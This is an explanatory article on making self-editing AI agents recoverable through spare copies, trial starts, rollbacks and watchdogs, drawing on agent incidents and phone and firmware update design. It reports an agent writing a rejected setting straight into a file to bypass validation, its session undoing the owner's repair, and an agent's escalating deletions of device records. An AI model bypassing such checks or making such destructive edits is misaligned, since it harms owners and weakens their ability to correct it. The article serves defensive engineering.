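# Keeping self-modifying AI agents recoverable when an update breaks the agent itself

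## How an agent edits itself, and how an edit can disable it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software performs it, and the result goes back to the model. Some agents can also change that software and their own instructions, settings and memory. A lasting change of this kind is called a self-edit. Self-edits let an agent fix its own bugs and build tools for frequent tasks, but a bad self-edit can disable the program that would have to repair it. Makers of phones, embedded devices and spacecraft have long faced a similar problem, and their solutions include spare copies of the software, trial starts, watchdog timers and rollback to an earlier version.

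Changing one line in a settings file can disable an agent. *How I Caused 10 Hours of AI Agent Downtime* (feralghost, 2026) describes how, in March 2026, a developer entered the name of a newer language model in an agent's settings file and went to bed. The installed agent software did not support that name, so every request failed silently, and the developer woke to ten hours of missed messages and a log full of errors. A person made that edit, but OpenClaw, the agent software for which feralghost then wrote a repair tool, also gives agents commands to change the same file themselves.

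Another operator asked an agent to find out why a phone app could no longer log in to the agent's gateway, the always-running process through which phones, browsers and chat apps reach the agent. The agent judged one stored device record to be stale and deleted it. When the phone still could not connect, the agent deleted a second record, and the web dashboard lost access too. It then changed how the gateway listened for connections, broke something else, and reversed the change. After about 45 minutes it wiped all the records and let every device register again, which took under a minute. The agent itself was working properly throughout and could read files, run commands and send its owner progress reports, but the changes it made caused new failures.

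### What there is to edit

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, which consists of learned numbers called weights, and a harness, the software and configuration that govern how the model runs. The paper lists seven jobs for the harness: running the loop of model calls and tool calls, offering tools and skills, assembling each input, keeping memory, shortening inputs that grow too long, scheduling work, and enforcing permissions while keeping logs. For recovery, it helps to look separately at the harness's code, its tools, its prompts and settings, and the agent's state, which is the data that survives a restart.

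Edits to the core code have the widest effect of any that leave the model unchanged. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, Hope, that had been rewriting its own implementation for 161 days when it was assessed. After people in public channels noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, the agent traced the fault to its sending code and added a guard against exact repeats. Edits to tools have a narrower effect. In the experiments in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent began with a tool that could only view or replace whole files, and a later version could show a range of lines and replace a single string.

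A prompt edit changes only text. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) gave a small open model three lines of instructions, which told it to think briefly, end with "Answer:", and give option letters for multiple-choice questions. The model then rewrote those lines after seeing a question it had got wrong. A settings edit, like feralghost's, changes one value in one file. A state edit might add a note to memory about how a user likes reports laid out. Changing the stored notes differs from changing the code that stores and retrieves them, a distinction Wei and colleagues also draw. Changing the code is much riskier because a fault there can affect every note.

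Zhang and colleagues envision agents that rewrite their own training scripts and so produce a model with new weights, but they kept the model fixed in their experiments.

A prompt works only as far as the model reads and follows it, as Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MOSS*, while a code edit takes effect regardless. So an agent with a bad prompt will usually still run and answer, but a bad line of code may stop it from running at all. Settings look like harmless text, but the harness treats them like code.

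All self-edits persist in storage, and later runs load them. Restarting is therefore an unreliable fix. It clears a fault that exists only in working memory, but if the fault is in a stored edit, the restart loads it again.

### How an edit breaks an agent

An edit can leave an agent in six conditions:

- it does not start;
- it starts and then hangs;
- it runs, but nobody can reach it;
- it runs and answers, but does worse work;
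- it can no longer edit or repair itself;
- it has damaged its own state, so that even a sound version starts from bad data.

These overlap, and one can lead to another.

An error in a settings file can easily keep an agent from starting. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway does not boot if its settings contain even one unknown key or value of the wrong type, and only diagnostic commands remain available. *I Broke the Gateway (Twice)*, an agent's first-person account, describes such a failure. The agent's owner wanted it to pass a link from a Telegram session to a WhatsApp group. The agent found a sample setting in a help page and tried to apply it with the proper command, which rejected it twice as invalid. The agent then used Python to write the setting directly into the file, bypassing the command's check, and restarted the gateway, which did not start properly. The setting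 was real, but it belonged one nesting level higher.

Public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine give some idea of how often self-edits fail outright. The system produces many successive versions of a coding agent and discards any that do not compile or can no longer edit code. According to calculations by He, 49% of the agents' attempts to edit themselves produced a working agent in the run on SWE-bench, a test made of real software issues, and 75% did in the run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote those edits. Current models presumably break their own code less often, so the figures are more useful as a warning than as an estimate of today's failure rate.

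A hang is harder to spot because the process still exists. OpenClaw's *Troubleshooting* index has an entry for a gateway on macOS that silently stops responding and resumes when someone touches the dashboard. A self-edit that introduces an infinite loop could produce the same symptom. Zhang and colleagues put a strict time limit on every run to guard against runaway behavior.

The same OpenClaw pages describe a gateway that is running but inaccessible because the address or login details no longer match, as happened with the locked-out phone. In feralghost's case, the broken connection was between the agent and its model, but a person waiting for a reply can't tell the two failures apart.

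Worse performance is probably the most common and least visible harm from a self-edit. In the SWE-bench run where agents edited themselves, a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The best score still rose from 20% to 50%, because the system kept an archive of versions and was more likely to build on the better ones. In a comparison run, where each working version replaced the one before it, the score also started at 20% but never rose above 23.3% in 80 rounds. A deployed agent that installs every edit over the previous version is much closer to the comparison run.

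In He's prompt experiment, a model rewrote its own three-line instructions to correct mistakes in its reasoning. The rewrites lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and only 4 of 27 beat the original. More than half of the newly wrong answers failed because they ran out of space, used another format or had no answer line. Much of the harm came from changes to the line that set the length and format of an answer, which most of the rewrites altered even though it had nothing to do with the reasoning mistakes. More lenient scoring recovers about half of the loss, and a larger model might well not have changed that line.

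A gradual problem can also end in a sudden failure. West AI Labs described one case in *how i took myself offline* (2026), a postmortem written in the voice of its agent Moto. A nightly job had replaced the gateway's code on disk but lacked permission to restart the gateway, so the old process kept running for almost eight hours, throwing an uncaught exception about every 35 minutes. No health check caught the exceptions. When a restart loaded the new code, the gateway restarted about 60 times in 31 minutes.

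An agent can lose the ability to edit itself and otherwise seem to work normally, which is why this loss is listed separately. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that rewrites its own code in running memory. Of 100 attempts to improve it on a mathematics test, four ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had altered the module that did the improving. (Performance dropped temporarily in 92 of the attempts, and 14 finished below their starting point.) The loss is obvious at once in a coding agent, which uses the same ability for its ordinary work. But an assistant that mostly answers messages could have a broken editing tool for weeks without anyone noticing until it needed a repair.

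Restoring the previous code does not repair damage that an edit did to the agent's state, such as a deleted device record or an overwritten memory. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that recovery has to cover skills, memory and caches as well as the code under version control.

### The editor inside the thing it edits

In ordinary software development, a programmer repairs a program using tools that don't depend on it. If a bug crashes a web browser, the programmer's text editor, compiler and terminal still work, so the programmer can read the error, write a correction and restart the browser.

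To repair a fault in itself, an agent must receive some sign of the fault, build an input for the model, reach the model, run its file-editing tool, save the change and restart. Each step runs through the harness, so an edit that breaks any of them also leaves the agent unable to repair the damage. Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) call this problem fate-sharing in *Exo*. Restarting is difficult even for a healthy agent because, as Cai and colleagues note, a process that has exited cannot start its own replacement.

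Agents do recover from many of their own mistakes. Yin and colleagues gave their agent an error handler that stopped a failing sequence of actions and carried the error message into the next step. They credit it for the low number of unexpected endings, and without it the agent's score on the mathematics test fell from 64.2% to 49.4%. Repair from inside is therefore worth having, but the handler runs in the same program as the agent, and four attempts still ended early.

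When an agent shares its fate with the system it edits, it can even undo a human's repair. In *I Broke the Gateway (Twice)*, the owner ran a repair command that removed the invalid setting the agent had written. The gateway came up for about three seconds, then crashed with the same error because the agent's session was still running and had restored the bad settings from its cache. The owner had to stop the gateway completely, delete the eleven lines in a text editor and start it again.

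The Moto postmortem concludes more generally that an agent running inside a system cannot safely judge whether to restart it, because the agent cannot see what other jobs are about to do or how new code will behave. The incident supports this less clearly than the postmortem suggests. The postmortem says the failure began with a restart that the agent ordered at 02:01, but the nightly job that did the damage ran on its own schedule half an hour later, and nothing in the timeline shows that it depended on the restart. The incident does support the point about visibility, since the agent did not know for almost eight hours that its own gateway was failing.

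The Darwin Gödel Machine logs are evidence against handing all editing to a second agent outside the first. In a variant of the experiment, the original, unmodified agent edited all its descendants, and He found that only 33% of its attempts on SWE-bench and 23% on Polyglot produced a working agent, well below the rates for self-editing. On SWE-bench, its success rate also fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, as the agents it was editing changed. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a link between the quality of an agent and the quality of its later edits, and here that link seems to favor self-editing. An outside agent is bad at repairs that require writing new code for an unfamiliar program, but it can restore an earlier version without understanding the code.

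### The four parts of a recovery path

A recovery path is everything needed to restore a working agent without relying on the broken one. It has four parts: a good copy to return to, a way to detect that the current version has failed, a way to switch to the copy, and an authority outside the agent's control that can order the switch and enforce it.

OpenClaw has most of this for its settings file, but a bad edit can still keep it down. It saves a trusted copy of the settings after every successful start. Its validation detects a malformed file, although feralghost's unsupported model name evidently got past the checks in place at the time. A repair command can restore the saved copy, but somebody has to run it, because the gateway does not restore the copy automatically, either at start-up or when it reloads its settings. The agent cannot run the command through a gateway that will not boot,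 and the operator may be asleep. feralghost complained that servers have had health checks and automatic rollback for decades while agent frameworks ship without them.

Authority is the easiest part to overlook because it matters only when the agent interferes with a repair. The session that restored its own bad setting was not trying to resist repair, but the repair held only after the owner stopped the session. Razzhigaev and colleagues place their agent's launcher and supervisor outside the code repository that the agent may edit. The supervisor handles the operator's stop command before the agent processes it.

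Engineers of phones and firmware, the software built into a device, faced this problem long before developers of AI agents did. A phone installs an update using the system that the update will replace. If the new version cannot start, the updater may be gone too, and no developer is there to connect a cable and repair it. A router may not have a screen, and nobody can visit a spacecraft. A maker may also send one update to millions of units, so a fault that owners cannot repair at home becomes very expensive. Engineers therefore had to build the recovery path into the device before sending the first update.

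Device makers have an easier task in one respect, because they can test an update before any customer's device receives it, and the same version then runs on many similar units. An agent, by contrast, may write an edit that has never run anywhere else.

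## Keeping two copies and trying the new one first

The most direct way to have a good copy to return to is to store two copies from the start. Each copy sits in a slot, a part of the storage that holds a complete, startable system. The device runs from one slot and writes an update into the other. Its first starts from the updated slot are trials. If the new version passes a test, the device confirms it and keeps using it. If not, the device returns to the old slot without anyone having to connect a cable. On Android phones, this scheme is called A/B updates, after the letters of the two slots.

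### An Android update from download to confirmation

Suppose a phone is running from slot A. The update engine, a background program in the ordinary system, writes the new version into slot B. The bootloader, a small program that runs first whenever the phone powers up, picks the slot to start. The two programs communicate through markers stored for each slot:

- bootable: the slot holds a correct system that the phone can start;
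- successful: the system in the slot has started and passed its checks;
- retry count: how many more times the bootloader will try to start a slot that is not yet successful;
- active: this is the slot to try at the next start.

Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* gives the order of events, which comes down to seven steps.

1. The update engine makes sure that slot A carries the successful marker, then marks slot B unbootable. From here on the bootloader will not start B.
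2. The engine writes the new version into B piece by piece, while the owner goes on using the phone.
3. It reads B back in full and compares the result with an expected hash, a short number that would come out differently if any of the data were wrong.
4. Some updates include a post-install program. The phone runs it from the new version while the old version is still in charge, and the update fails unless the program exits cleanly.
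5. The engine makes B the active slot. In the Pixel code that the Android Open Source Project (2023) published, this step also clears B's unbootable and successful markers and sets its retry count to 3.
6. The phone restarts, and the bootloader starts B.
7. The update verifier, a program in the new system, checks that B's data is intact and marks B successful.

The order of the steps protects the phone if something interrupts the update. If the battery dies during step 2, slot A is still active and slot B is still unbootable, so the phone restarts from A and can discard the partial update. The phone can try to start from B only after the engine has written and checked all of it.

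The bootloader must never set the successful marker itself, according to the Android Open Source Project's instructions to device makers. This makes sense because the bootloader cannot observe whether the system came up after it hands over control. The new system has to set the marker, and if it doesn't, the bootloader treats the missing marker as a failure.

A slot marked successful should be able to start, run and update itself. The engine marks the running slot successful even while the phone's user interface is crashing in a loop, because a further update can still repair the interface. This standard is also useful for self-editing agents. It would accept a new version with an annoying bug but reject one that answers messages and can no longer accept a repair.

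Irreversible changes have to wait until the update is confirmed. The verifier starts its check before Android's app services start, because those services could make changes that prevent a safe rollback. On Pixels, the code that marks a slot successful then raises an anti-rollback counter to stop the phone from starting older versions with known security holes. Raising the counter earlier could prevent the phone from returning to the old version during the trial.

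### One failed update, start by start

Now suppose that the new version in slot B crashes every time it starts. The bootloader has three retries to spend.

| Start | B's retry count beforehand | What the bootloader does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | lowers the count to 2 and starts B | B crashes, the phone restarts |
| 2 | 2 | lowers the count to 1 and starts B | B crashes, the phone restarts |
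| 3 | 1 | lowers the count to 0 and starts B | B crashes, the phone restarts |
| 4 | 0 | marks B unbootable and starts A | the old version comes up |

At the fourth start, slot B has no retries left and is not marked successful, so the bootloader stops trying it and looks for another slot that is both bootable and marked successful. Slot A qualifies because of step 1. If no slot qualified, the bootloader would start a recovery program or show an error message. The owner sees a slow restart and then the phone as it was before the update. Google's update software typically does not report the fallback.

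The bootloader needs only a counter that goes down and a rule for what to do when it reaches zero. It doesn't need any information about why B crashed. But the counter goes down only when the phone restarts. If B hangs without crashing, the count stays at 2 until something forces a restart, which is what a watchdog does.

The rule for a retry count of 0 is also easy to get slightly wrong. A version can fail twice, start on its third and last try, and be marked successful with a retry count of 0. McAllister (2026), in *[PATCH] android_ab*, reported that the Android support in U-Boot, a bootloader for embedded devices, passed over such slots. The written rule accepted any intact slot that had tries left or had already started successfully, but the code checked only the tries, so at the next restart it would ignore a version that the device had just confirmed. McAllister's correction added one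 condition, and Korpershoek (2026), in *[PATCH v2] android_ab*, approved it nearly three months later. Anyone writing a supervisor for an agent should test this case, because it comes up only after a trial that nearly failed.

### What the update must leave alone

The fallback is useful only if the update has not changed it. Android therefore forbids updates to modify anything the running slot uses, including parts of the storage that exist in only one copy. The update engine may read from the current slot, but it writes only to the unused one. It also does not change the partition table, which records where each slot is.

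Android Open Source Project's *Implement A/B updates* also bars the rest of the system from modifying the slots' contents. Many updates contain only the differences between two versions, and the phone builds the new slot by applying those differences to the old slot's data. If another program had changed that data, the result could fail its hash check. RAUC is an open-source tool that updates embedded Linux devices. According to the *Integration* chapter of its manual, RAUC must reliably detect which slot is running, or it can't determine which slots are safe to overwrite.

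AI agents often break this rule. An agent that edits its own source file in place overwrites the slot it is running from. Moto's nightly job did much the same to its gateway. An agent can also break the rule less obviously, by copying its code into a second folder, editing only the copy, and then upgrading a software library that both folders use, which may break both copies.

On a phone, both slots share the owner's photos and messages by design, which causes problems when a new version converts the data. The markers are also stored outside the slots, and a power cut while the device is writing them could leave it with no valid record of which slot to start. U-Boot's *Android A/B updates* describes an optional backup copy of the markers for that case.

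### Snapshots and simpler counters

Two full slots need about 9 GB on a Pixel, against 4.5 GB for a single copy, according to Android Open Source Project's *Virtual A/B overview*. Virtual A/B, now Android's main update mechanism, avoids most of that extra storage. The phone keeps a second copy only of the parts that the bootloader uses. For everything else, it writes the changes into a snapshot, a separate file that it overlays on the old data when starting the new version. The old data stays unchanged during the trial. After a confirmed start, the phone merges the snapshot into the old data and frees the space. With compression, the snapshot takes about 2.1 GB, so an update needs 6.6 GB in total, most of which is permanently in use anyway.

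The newer scheme saves space, but its merge destroys the previous version soon after the update is confirmed, whereas the older scheme keeps that version in its slot until the next update overwrites it. A phone that confirms a merged update too early therefore has no local copy to go back to. Few agents need to save space this way, because a harness is small compared with a phone's operating system, and several complete copies take up little storage.

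Other embedded devices use the same logic with fewer markers. U-Boot's *Boot Count Limit* describes a single counter that rises by one at each restart while an update is on trial. When the counter exceeds a set limit, U-Boot runs an alternative start command, which the device maker can set to load the old version. An application in the new system has to reset the counter to zero after a successful start. If the maker sets a limit but doesn't define the alternative command, U-Boot stops at an interactive prompt, which leaves a device with no keyboard effectively unusable.

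With RAUC, U-Boot can keep a counter of remaining tries for each slot. U-Boot's *RAUC Bootmeth* explains that U-Boot tries the slots in a fixed order and lowers a slot's counter by one each time it starts that slot. Something in the running system must restore the counter after each good start, or even a healthy device would run out of tries. An option resets all the counters once every slot has reached zero, so that the device keeps trying instead of locking up in the bootloader.

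RAUC's scheme counts every start, whereas Android stops counting once a slot is successful. Android's retry count therefore doesn't help when a version that worked in March stops starting in May. Phone software in a read-only slot rarely breaks by itself, but an agent's surroundings change all the time. Its memory grows, its login tokens expire, and its provider retires models. Counting every start seems the better choice for agents.

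### MOSS: a trial and a fallback for an agent

MOSS, the system by Cai and colleagues, allows changes to the source code of an OpenClaw agent's harness, and it replaces the agent much as a phone replaces its operating system. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment that holds a program and everything it needs. A container starts from a stored image, so images serve as the slots. The host daemon fills the bootloader's role, though it does much more. It is a permanent background process that runs on the host machine, outside the container, and can stop the container and start another.

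An update begins with conversations in which the agent did badly. A scheduled scan picks out recent ones, and the owner can flag others. An external coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex then finds the cause, plans a fix and writes it as a single commit, with one review after the plan and another after the code. The daemon builds a candidate image from the commit while the current agent keeps working.

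Code review misses faults that appear only when a program runs, so MOSS runs the candidate before anyone depends on it. The daemon starts several trial workers, short-lived containers built from the same image it would later install. In each worker, the new agent makes several attempts at the tasks the old one failed, because a single success might be luck. The workers have isolated networking and no access to the owner's stored data. An evaluation step scores each task on four to seven criteria that it set before the editing began, and a final step decides whether the candidate is ready.

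A candidate that passes is deployed only if the owner consents. The owner gets a message through the usual chat and can inspect the plan, the code changes and the scores before agreeing, typically by telling the agent to go ahead. The gateway then writes a request to a file, which the daemon checks every two seconds. When the daemon finds a request, it restarts the container from the candidate image. The owner's sessions, memory, credentials and agent settings are stored on a separate volume, so the new container uses them unchanged.

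Then comes the trial start. For 90 seconds the daemon probes the new agent every 5 seconds, and each probe consists of four health checks:

- the agent's last heartbeat, its regular sign of life, is no more than 30 seconds old;
- the container is running;
- two status commands, which query OpenClaw itself, succeed.

Three passes in a row confirm the new version. If they don't come within the window, the daemon rolls back to the last known good image. It takes that image's name from its own record and ignores whatever the swap request contains, because a stale request could otherwise trap the system in a loop, according to Cai and colleagues. For example, an old request might name a fallback image that has since turned out to be broken, and a daemon that used that name would roll back to the broken image. After a confirmation or a rollback, the agent then running receives a message with the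 outcome, so the owner can find out.

MOSS also differs from Android by having a process outside the new version confirm the update. This is clearly right for an agent that rewrites itself, because its edits could change the code that reports success. A phone's update verifier, by contrast, comes from the manufacturer, which has tested it.

However, swapping back to the old image doesn't restore the agent's settings, which are stored outside the image on the shared volume. After a mistake like feralghost's, MOSS could restore all of the agent's code and the agent would still send its requests to the wrong model. Settings that can stop an agent from working belong in the slot with the code, or at least need a saved copy that the daemon restores at the same time.

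#### The case study

Cai and colleagues tested MOSS on four tasks from a benchmark for agents of this kind. Two tasks asked the agent to check whether support tickets had met their deadlines, and two asked it to trace failing restocking jobs through several services. Each pair had one task in Chinese and one in English. OpenClaw ran with DeepSeek V3.2, an open model from 2025. The agent's typical mistake was to report on some of the tickets and declare the data for the rest incomplete.

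MOSS traced this to the harness. The agent tended to bundle several lookups into one shell command, and the harness returned the merged output without marking which part belonged to which lookup. The fix changed three files and added 177 lines. It blocks the bundled commands and attaches a hint when a result covers several items.

After one round, the mean score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the gain came from one task, which rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The other three ended between 0.46 and 0.55, below the benchmark's pass mark of 0.75. Each figure is the mean of three attempts.

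This is decent evidence that the loop can find and fix a real fault in a large harness, but weak evidence that the new agent is better overall, because it was tested on the same four tasks that supplied the evidence of failure. The typical self-edit by Zhang and colleagues' agents broke almost as many tasks as it fixed, and retesting only the tasks that had failed before would have missed the newly broken ones.

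The gap in evidence is larger for recovery. The daemon swapped in a new image at least once, with the consent step set to automatic, but Cai and colleagues report no trial in which a candidate failed its probes and the daemon went back to the old image. MOSS's rollback design is sensible, but these results don't show that it works. A basic test would be easy to run. It could give the daemon one image that exits at once, one that hangs after twenty seconds and one that starts normally but cannot reach its model, and check which ones it rolls back.

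### Running old and new side by side

Operators of large web services often avoid switching abruptly to a new version. In a blue-green deployment, they run the complete old and new systems at once and move all traffic over when the new one appears to work. In a canary deployment, they send a small share of the traffic to the new version and monitor it. Either method gives a longer and more realistic trial than 90 seconds of probes, and the old version keeps serving users during the trial.

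Cai and colleagues considered both and rejected them. An OpenClaw agent is a single instance tied to one body of state, which two running versions would have to share or split. If the owner asks the old version for a reminder on Friday, and the next message, moving it to Thursday, goes to the new version, then with separate memories the new version has no reminder to move. If the versions share a memory, two programs with different code write to the same files. To avoid these problems, an operator would have to keep each conversation on one version or convert the state back and forth, and Cai and colleagues judged that a swap was simpler.

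Whether this argument holds depends on the agent. LinkedIn's customer support agent, which revises its own prompts through an automatic search, carries nothing from one session to the next beyond what a conversation needs. Anything that lasts longer goes into versioned files, which must first pass an evaluation. This let Wang, Tu and colleagues (*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, 2026) run the old agent and the self-revised one side by side on live traffic for two weeks, with half of the users assigned to each and every user kept on the same version throughout. Pinning users to a version, which Cai and colleagues counted as a drawback, is easy with thousands of users and no stored memory. An agent with one owner and one memory can't be tested this way, because there are no separate groups of users to assign to each version.

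LinkedIn learned far more from the comparison than it could have from a health check. With the new version, the share of questions that users resolved through self-service rose by 9 percentage points, and the share of requests that the agent routed correctly rose by 30.6 points. LinkedIn also tries new ways of running the agent in low-traffic workflows first and can return to the previous versioned file if a safeguard trips. When a search index was corrupted, rebuilding it took hours. The operators learned to redirect queries to a pool of known-safe content, in effect a second slot for knowledge, which cut recovery to minutes.

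*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) suggests that splitting traffic between the old and new versions may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarizes. An agent that changes records may need a shadow mode, in which the new version receives real inputs but its actions have no effect, or a mode in which a person approves each action. Lonkar's framework is theoretical and has been simulated statistically but not tested on a real agent. Still, shadow mode answers much of Cai and colleagues' objection, because the new version could work from a copy of the owner's state and never write to the original.

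MOSS's trial workers are already close to this, but they replay old tasks without the owner's data. A fault that appears only with a particular owner's overgrown memory file will therefore pass the trial and show up after the swap. Giving the workers a copy of the data would catch more such faults, but it would also expose the owner's private messages to unproven code. The copy should leave out the credentials in any case.

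Lonkar adds the condition that the new version must not change itself during its trial, since it would then no longer be the version that passed the earlier tests. Phones meet this condition automatically because their slots are read-only in normal use. A self-editing agent can break it within a minute of starting, so its supervisor should block self-edits until it confirms the new version.

### How many passes should confirm an agent?

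MOSS's rule of three passes in a row will catch an agent that never starts, because such an agent fails every probe. The rule is much worse at catching an agent that works only some of the time.

Ninety seconds with a probe every five seconds gives 18 probes. Take a faulty agent that passes each probe with probability one half, independently of the others. To find how often MOSS would roll it back, count the sequences of passes and failures that never contain three passes in a row, and write *N*(*n*) for the number of such sequences of length *n*. Any such sequence of three or more probes ends in a failure, in a failure and one pass, or in a failure and two passes. Cutting off that ending leaves a shorter sequence of the same kind, so

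*N*(*n*) = *N*(*n* − 1) + *N*(*n* − 2) + *N*(*n* − 3).

All sequences of fewer than three probes qualify, so *N*(0) = 1, *N*(1) = 2 and *N*(2) = 4. The next values are 7, 13, 24, 44 and 81, and the series reaches *N*(18) = 66,012. There are 2^18 = 262,144 possible sequences, all equally likely. The chance of a rollback is therefore 66,012 / 262,144, or 25.2%, and the faulty agent is confirmed 74.8% of the time.

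The figure is high because the agent gets many chances. Any particular three probes all pass only one time in eight, but a run of three can begin at any of 16 places in the window, and the daemon stops at the first one. Even an agent that fails 70% of its probes would be confirmed about 28% of the time. Lonkar warns against a related statistical mistake, repeatedly checking a running trial with a test designed for a single look.

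Requiring a longer run of passes helps, but it also rejects more good versions. The table assumes that a sound agent passes 95% of its probes, perhaps because a status command sometimes times out on a busy machine. The last column gives the latest time the agent can finish starting and still collect enough passes, with probes every 5 seconds from 5 to 90 seconds.

| Passes in a row required | Faulty agent confirmed | Sound agent rolled back | Agent must be up within |
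|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | under 0.001% | 80 s |
| 6 | 11% | 0.6% | 65 s |
| 9 | 1.1% | 9% | 50 s |
| 18 | 0.0004% | 60% | 5 s |

Requiring six passes in a row looks clearly better than requiring three. It confirms a sound agent 15 seconds later but cuts the error rate for the half-working one to about a seventh. Requiring nine works well only with a longer window. With a three-minute window, it would confirm the faulty agent 2.8% of the time and roll back a sound one 0.3% of the time. But if an update were completely dead, the owner would be without an agent for three minutes instead of a minute and a half, because the old container has already stopped.

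Android's rule is even more lenient by this measure. It requires only one good start in three attempts, so a version that starts half the time would be confirmed in seven cases out of eight. Retries have another purpose, which is to avoid rejecting a good update because of a temporary problem such as a power cut. An agent's supervisor could allow a few attempts at starting and run a demanding test within each one.

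Real faults mostly violate the assumption that probes are independent. Moto's gateway, for example, restarted about once every 31 seconds. If it answered for as little as 15 seconds in each cycle, three probes in a row would fall inside that stretch, and MOSS's rule would confirm the gateway every time. Requiring nine passes in a row would have caught the fault, since nine probes span 40 seconds, longer than a full cycle. An agent that hangs just after sending a heartbeat also keeps passing the heartbeat check for the next 30 seconds, or six probes, so only the two status commands can reveal the hang during that time.

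A better probe may help more than requiring more consecutive passes. None of MOSS's four checks requires the new agent to do any work after the swap. The daemon could send a test message for the agent to answer through its model, then have the agent edit a scratch file and read it back. This would expose an unsupported model name, a dead connection or a broken editing tool within seconds, and it comes close to Android's requirement that a successful system can still update itself. Because the test needs a model call or two, a supervisor would run it once, after the simpler probes have passed. It would not catch an agent that has merely become worse at its job.

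## Watchdogs, restarts and reduced modes

A trial start lasts only minutes, but the confirmed agent may then run for months, and something has to detect when it stops working. The operating system reports when a process crashes but not when it hangs. Embedded devices catch hangs with a watchdog timer, a counter that runs down to zero and then resets the processor. The running program prevents the reset by regularly setting the counter back to its starting value, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. If the program hangs, the kicks stop and the device restarts without anyone having to diagnose the fault.

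### Why a watchdog must be independent

*Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* (Ganssle, 2011) describes how the Clementine spacecraft lost half its mission without an active watchdog timer. In May 1994, Clementine had finished mapping the Moon and was due to visit an asteroid when its computer locked up, apparently with at least one thruster firing. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. A hardware reset then worked, but almost no fuel was left. The designers had written a time limit to stop runaway thrusters, but it was part of the software that hung. The processor had a built-in watchdog, but the project left it unused over the lead software designer's objections.

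Ganssle argues that a watchdog should have its own clock, because the processor's clock can fail too, and that the software it monitors should not be able to interfere with it. The watchdog should also reset the attached hardware, since crashed code may have left the hardware in a strange state. An agent's watchdog is usually a program, but it needs the same independence. It should run as a separate process that the agent cannot edit, with permission to stop a hung agent.

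Programmers can also defeat a watchdog by accident if they put the kick in a timer interrupt for convenience. A timer interrupt is a short routine that the processor runs at fixed intervals regardless of what the main program is doing. It can therefore keep kicking after the main program hangs, so the reset never comes, as Koopman (2010) points out in *Top Two Mistakes with Watchdog Timers*. Microchip's *Intended Use of the Watchdog* allows the kick in an interrupt only if the routine first checks flags showing that the various parts of the program have run correctly.

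A later post on Koopman's blog, *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* (2014), makes such reports a general rule. Every task reports when it finishes a round of work, and the program kicks the watchdog only if all have reported, so one dead task causes a reset. Ganssle's version counts how often each task has run and withholds the kick if any count is outside its normal range, so it also catches a task that runs too often.

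According to *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, a watchdog failed to restart the main computer on NASA's Curiosity rover in early 2013 because something in the software kept resetting the watchdog's timers. Several software tasks had hung after errors in flash memory, and the computer could no longer turn off for its regular battery recharge. The rover could have lost power within three to six days. Controllers bypassed the flight software and switched to the backup computer within 16 hours of the first error message. Engineers later added a timer that limits how long the computer can stay on.

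Some engineers reject watchdogs. One reader of Koopman's blog argued that a guaranteed restart makes programmers careless, and that a random reset is unacceptable anyway. The reply on the blog was to keep the watchdog but treat even a single reset as a serious engineering failure. Ganssle describes a company that heard its product was getting slower with age, and found that the watchdog was restarting the processor up to several thousand times a second. Nobody had noticed because each restart was too quick to see. An agent's supervisor should therefore report every restart to the owner, including those that worked.

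### How many missed heartbeats should raise an alarm

A supervisor that monitors heartbeats needs a limit on how long an agent can go without sending one. Suppose an agent sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds, 1% of heartbeats get lost at random, and the supervisor raises an alarm after three misses in a row. If the agent fails just after sending a heartbeat, the supervisor raises the alarm 90 seconds later.

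To find how often a healthy agent sets off the alarm, let *E*(*r*) be the average number of heartbeats before the first run of *r* misses, and *p* the chance of losing one. A run of *r* misses needs a run of *r* − 1 misses and then one more. That next heartbeat is lost with probability *p*, and otherwise the count starts again from nothing. So

*E*(*r*) = *E*(*r* − 1) + 1 + (1 − *p*) *E*(*r*), which gives *E*(*r*) = (*E*(*r* − 1) + 1) / *p*.

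With *p* = 0.01 and *E*(0) = 0, the values are 100, 10,100, 1,010,100 and 101,010,100.

| Misses in a row before the alarm | Longest time to detect a dead agent | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 s | 50 minutes |
| 2 | 60 s | 3.5 days |
| 3 | 90 s | 351 days |
| 4 | 120 s | 96 years |

Requiring one more missed heartbeat before raising an alarm adds 30 seconds to detection and makes false alarms about a hundred times rarer. Sending heartbeats more often works even better. If the agent sends one every 10 seconds and the supervisor raises an alarm after four misses, the supervisor detects a dead agent within 40 seconds and raises a false alarm about once in 32 years.

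These figures, like those for MOSS's probes, assume independent failures. But if a backup job slows the machine for two minutes, the heartbeats all stop together, and the settings in every row of the table produce a false alarm. The limit should therefore be longer than the longest pause in normal use, even if the formula gives a shorter one.

The rule for counting failed probes also affects how often a watchdog raises false alarms. The repair tool that feralghost wrote after ten hours of downtime probes the agent every 30 seconds. After any three failures within three minutes, consecutive or not, it restarts the agent and restores its last good settings. If 1% of probes failed at random, this rule would cause about ten unnecessary restarts a year, compared with about one if the failures had to be consecutive.

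A more serious problem is that the tool's default probe, which checks the gateway's health status, may not detect the mistake that led feralghost to write the tool. OpenClaw's *Restart and supervision* explains that in current versions, the `/healthz` address proves only that the gateway is alive, while `/readyz` covers the configured chat channels. A gateway with an unsupported model name is still alive, so if the probe checks only for that, the tool will miss the fault. It will also save the faulty settings as its new good copy, because it updates the copy whenever the agent looks healthy after a change.

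### When one step takes half an hour

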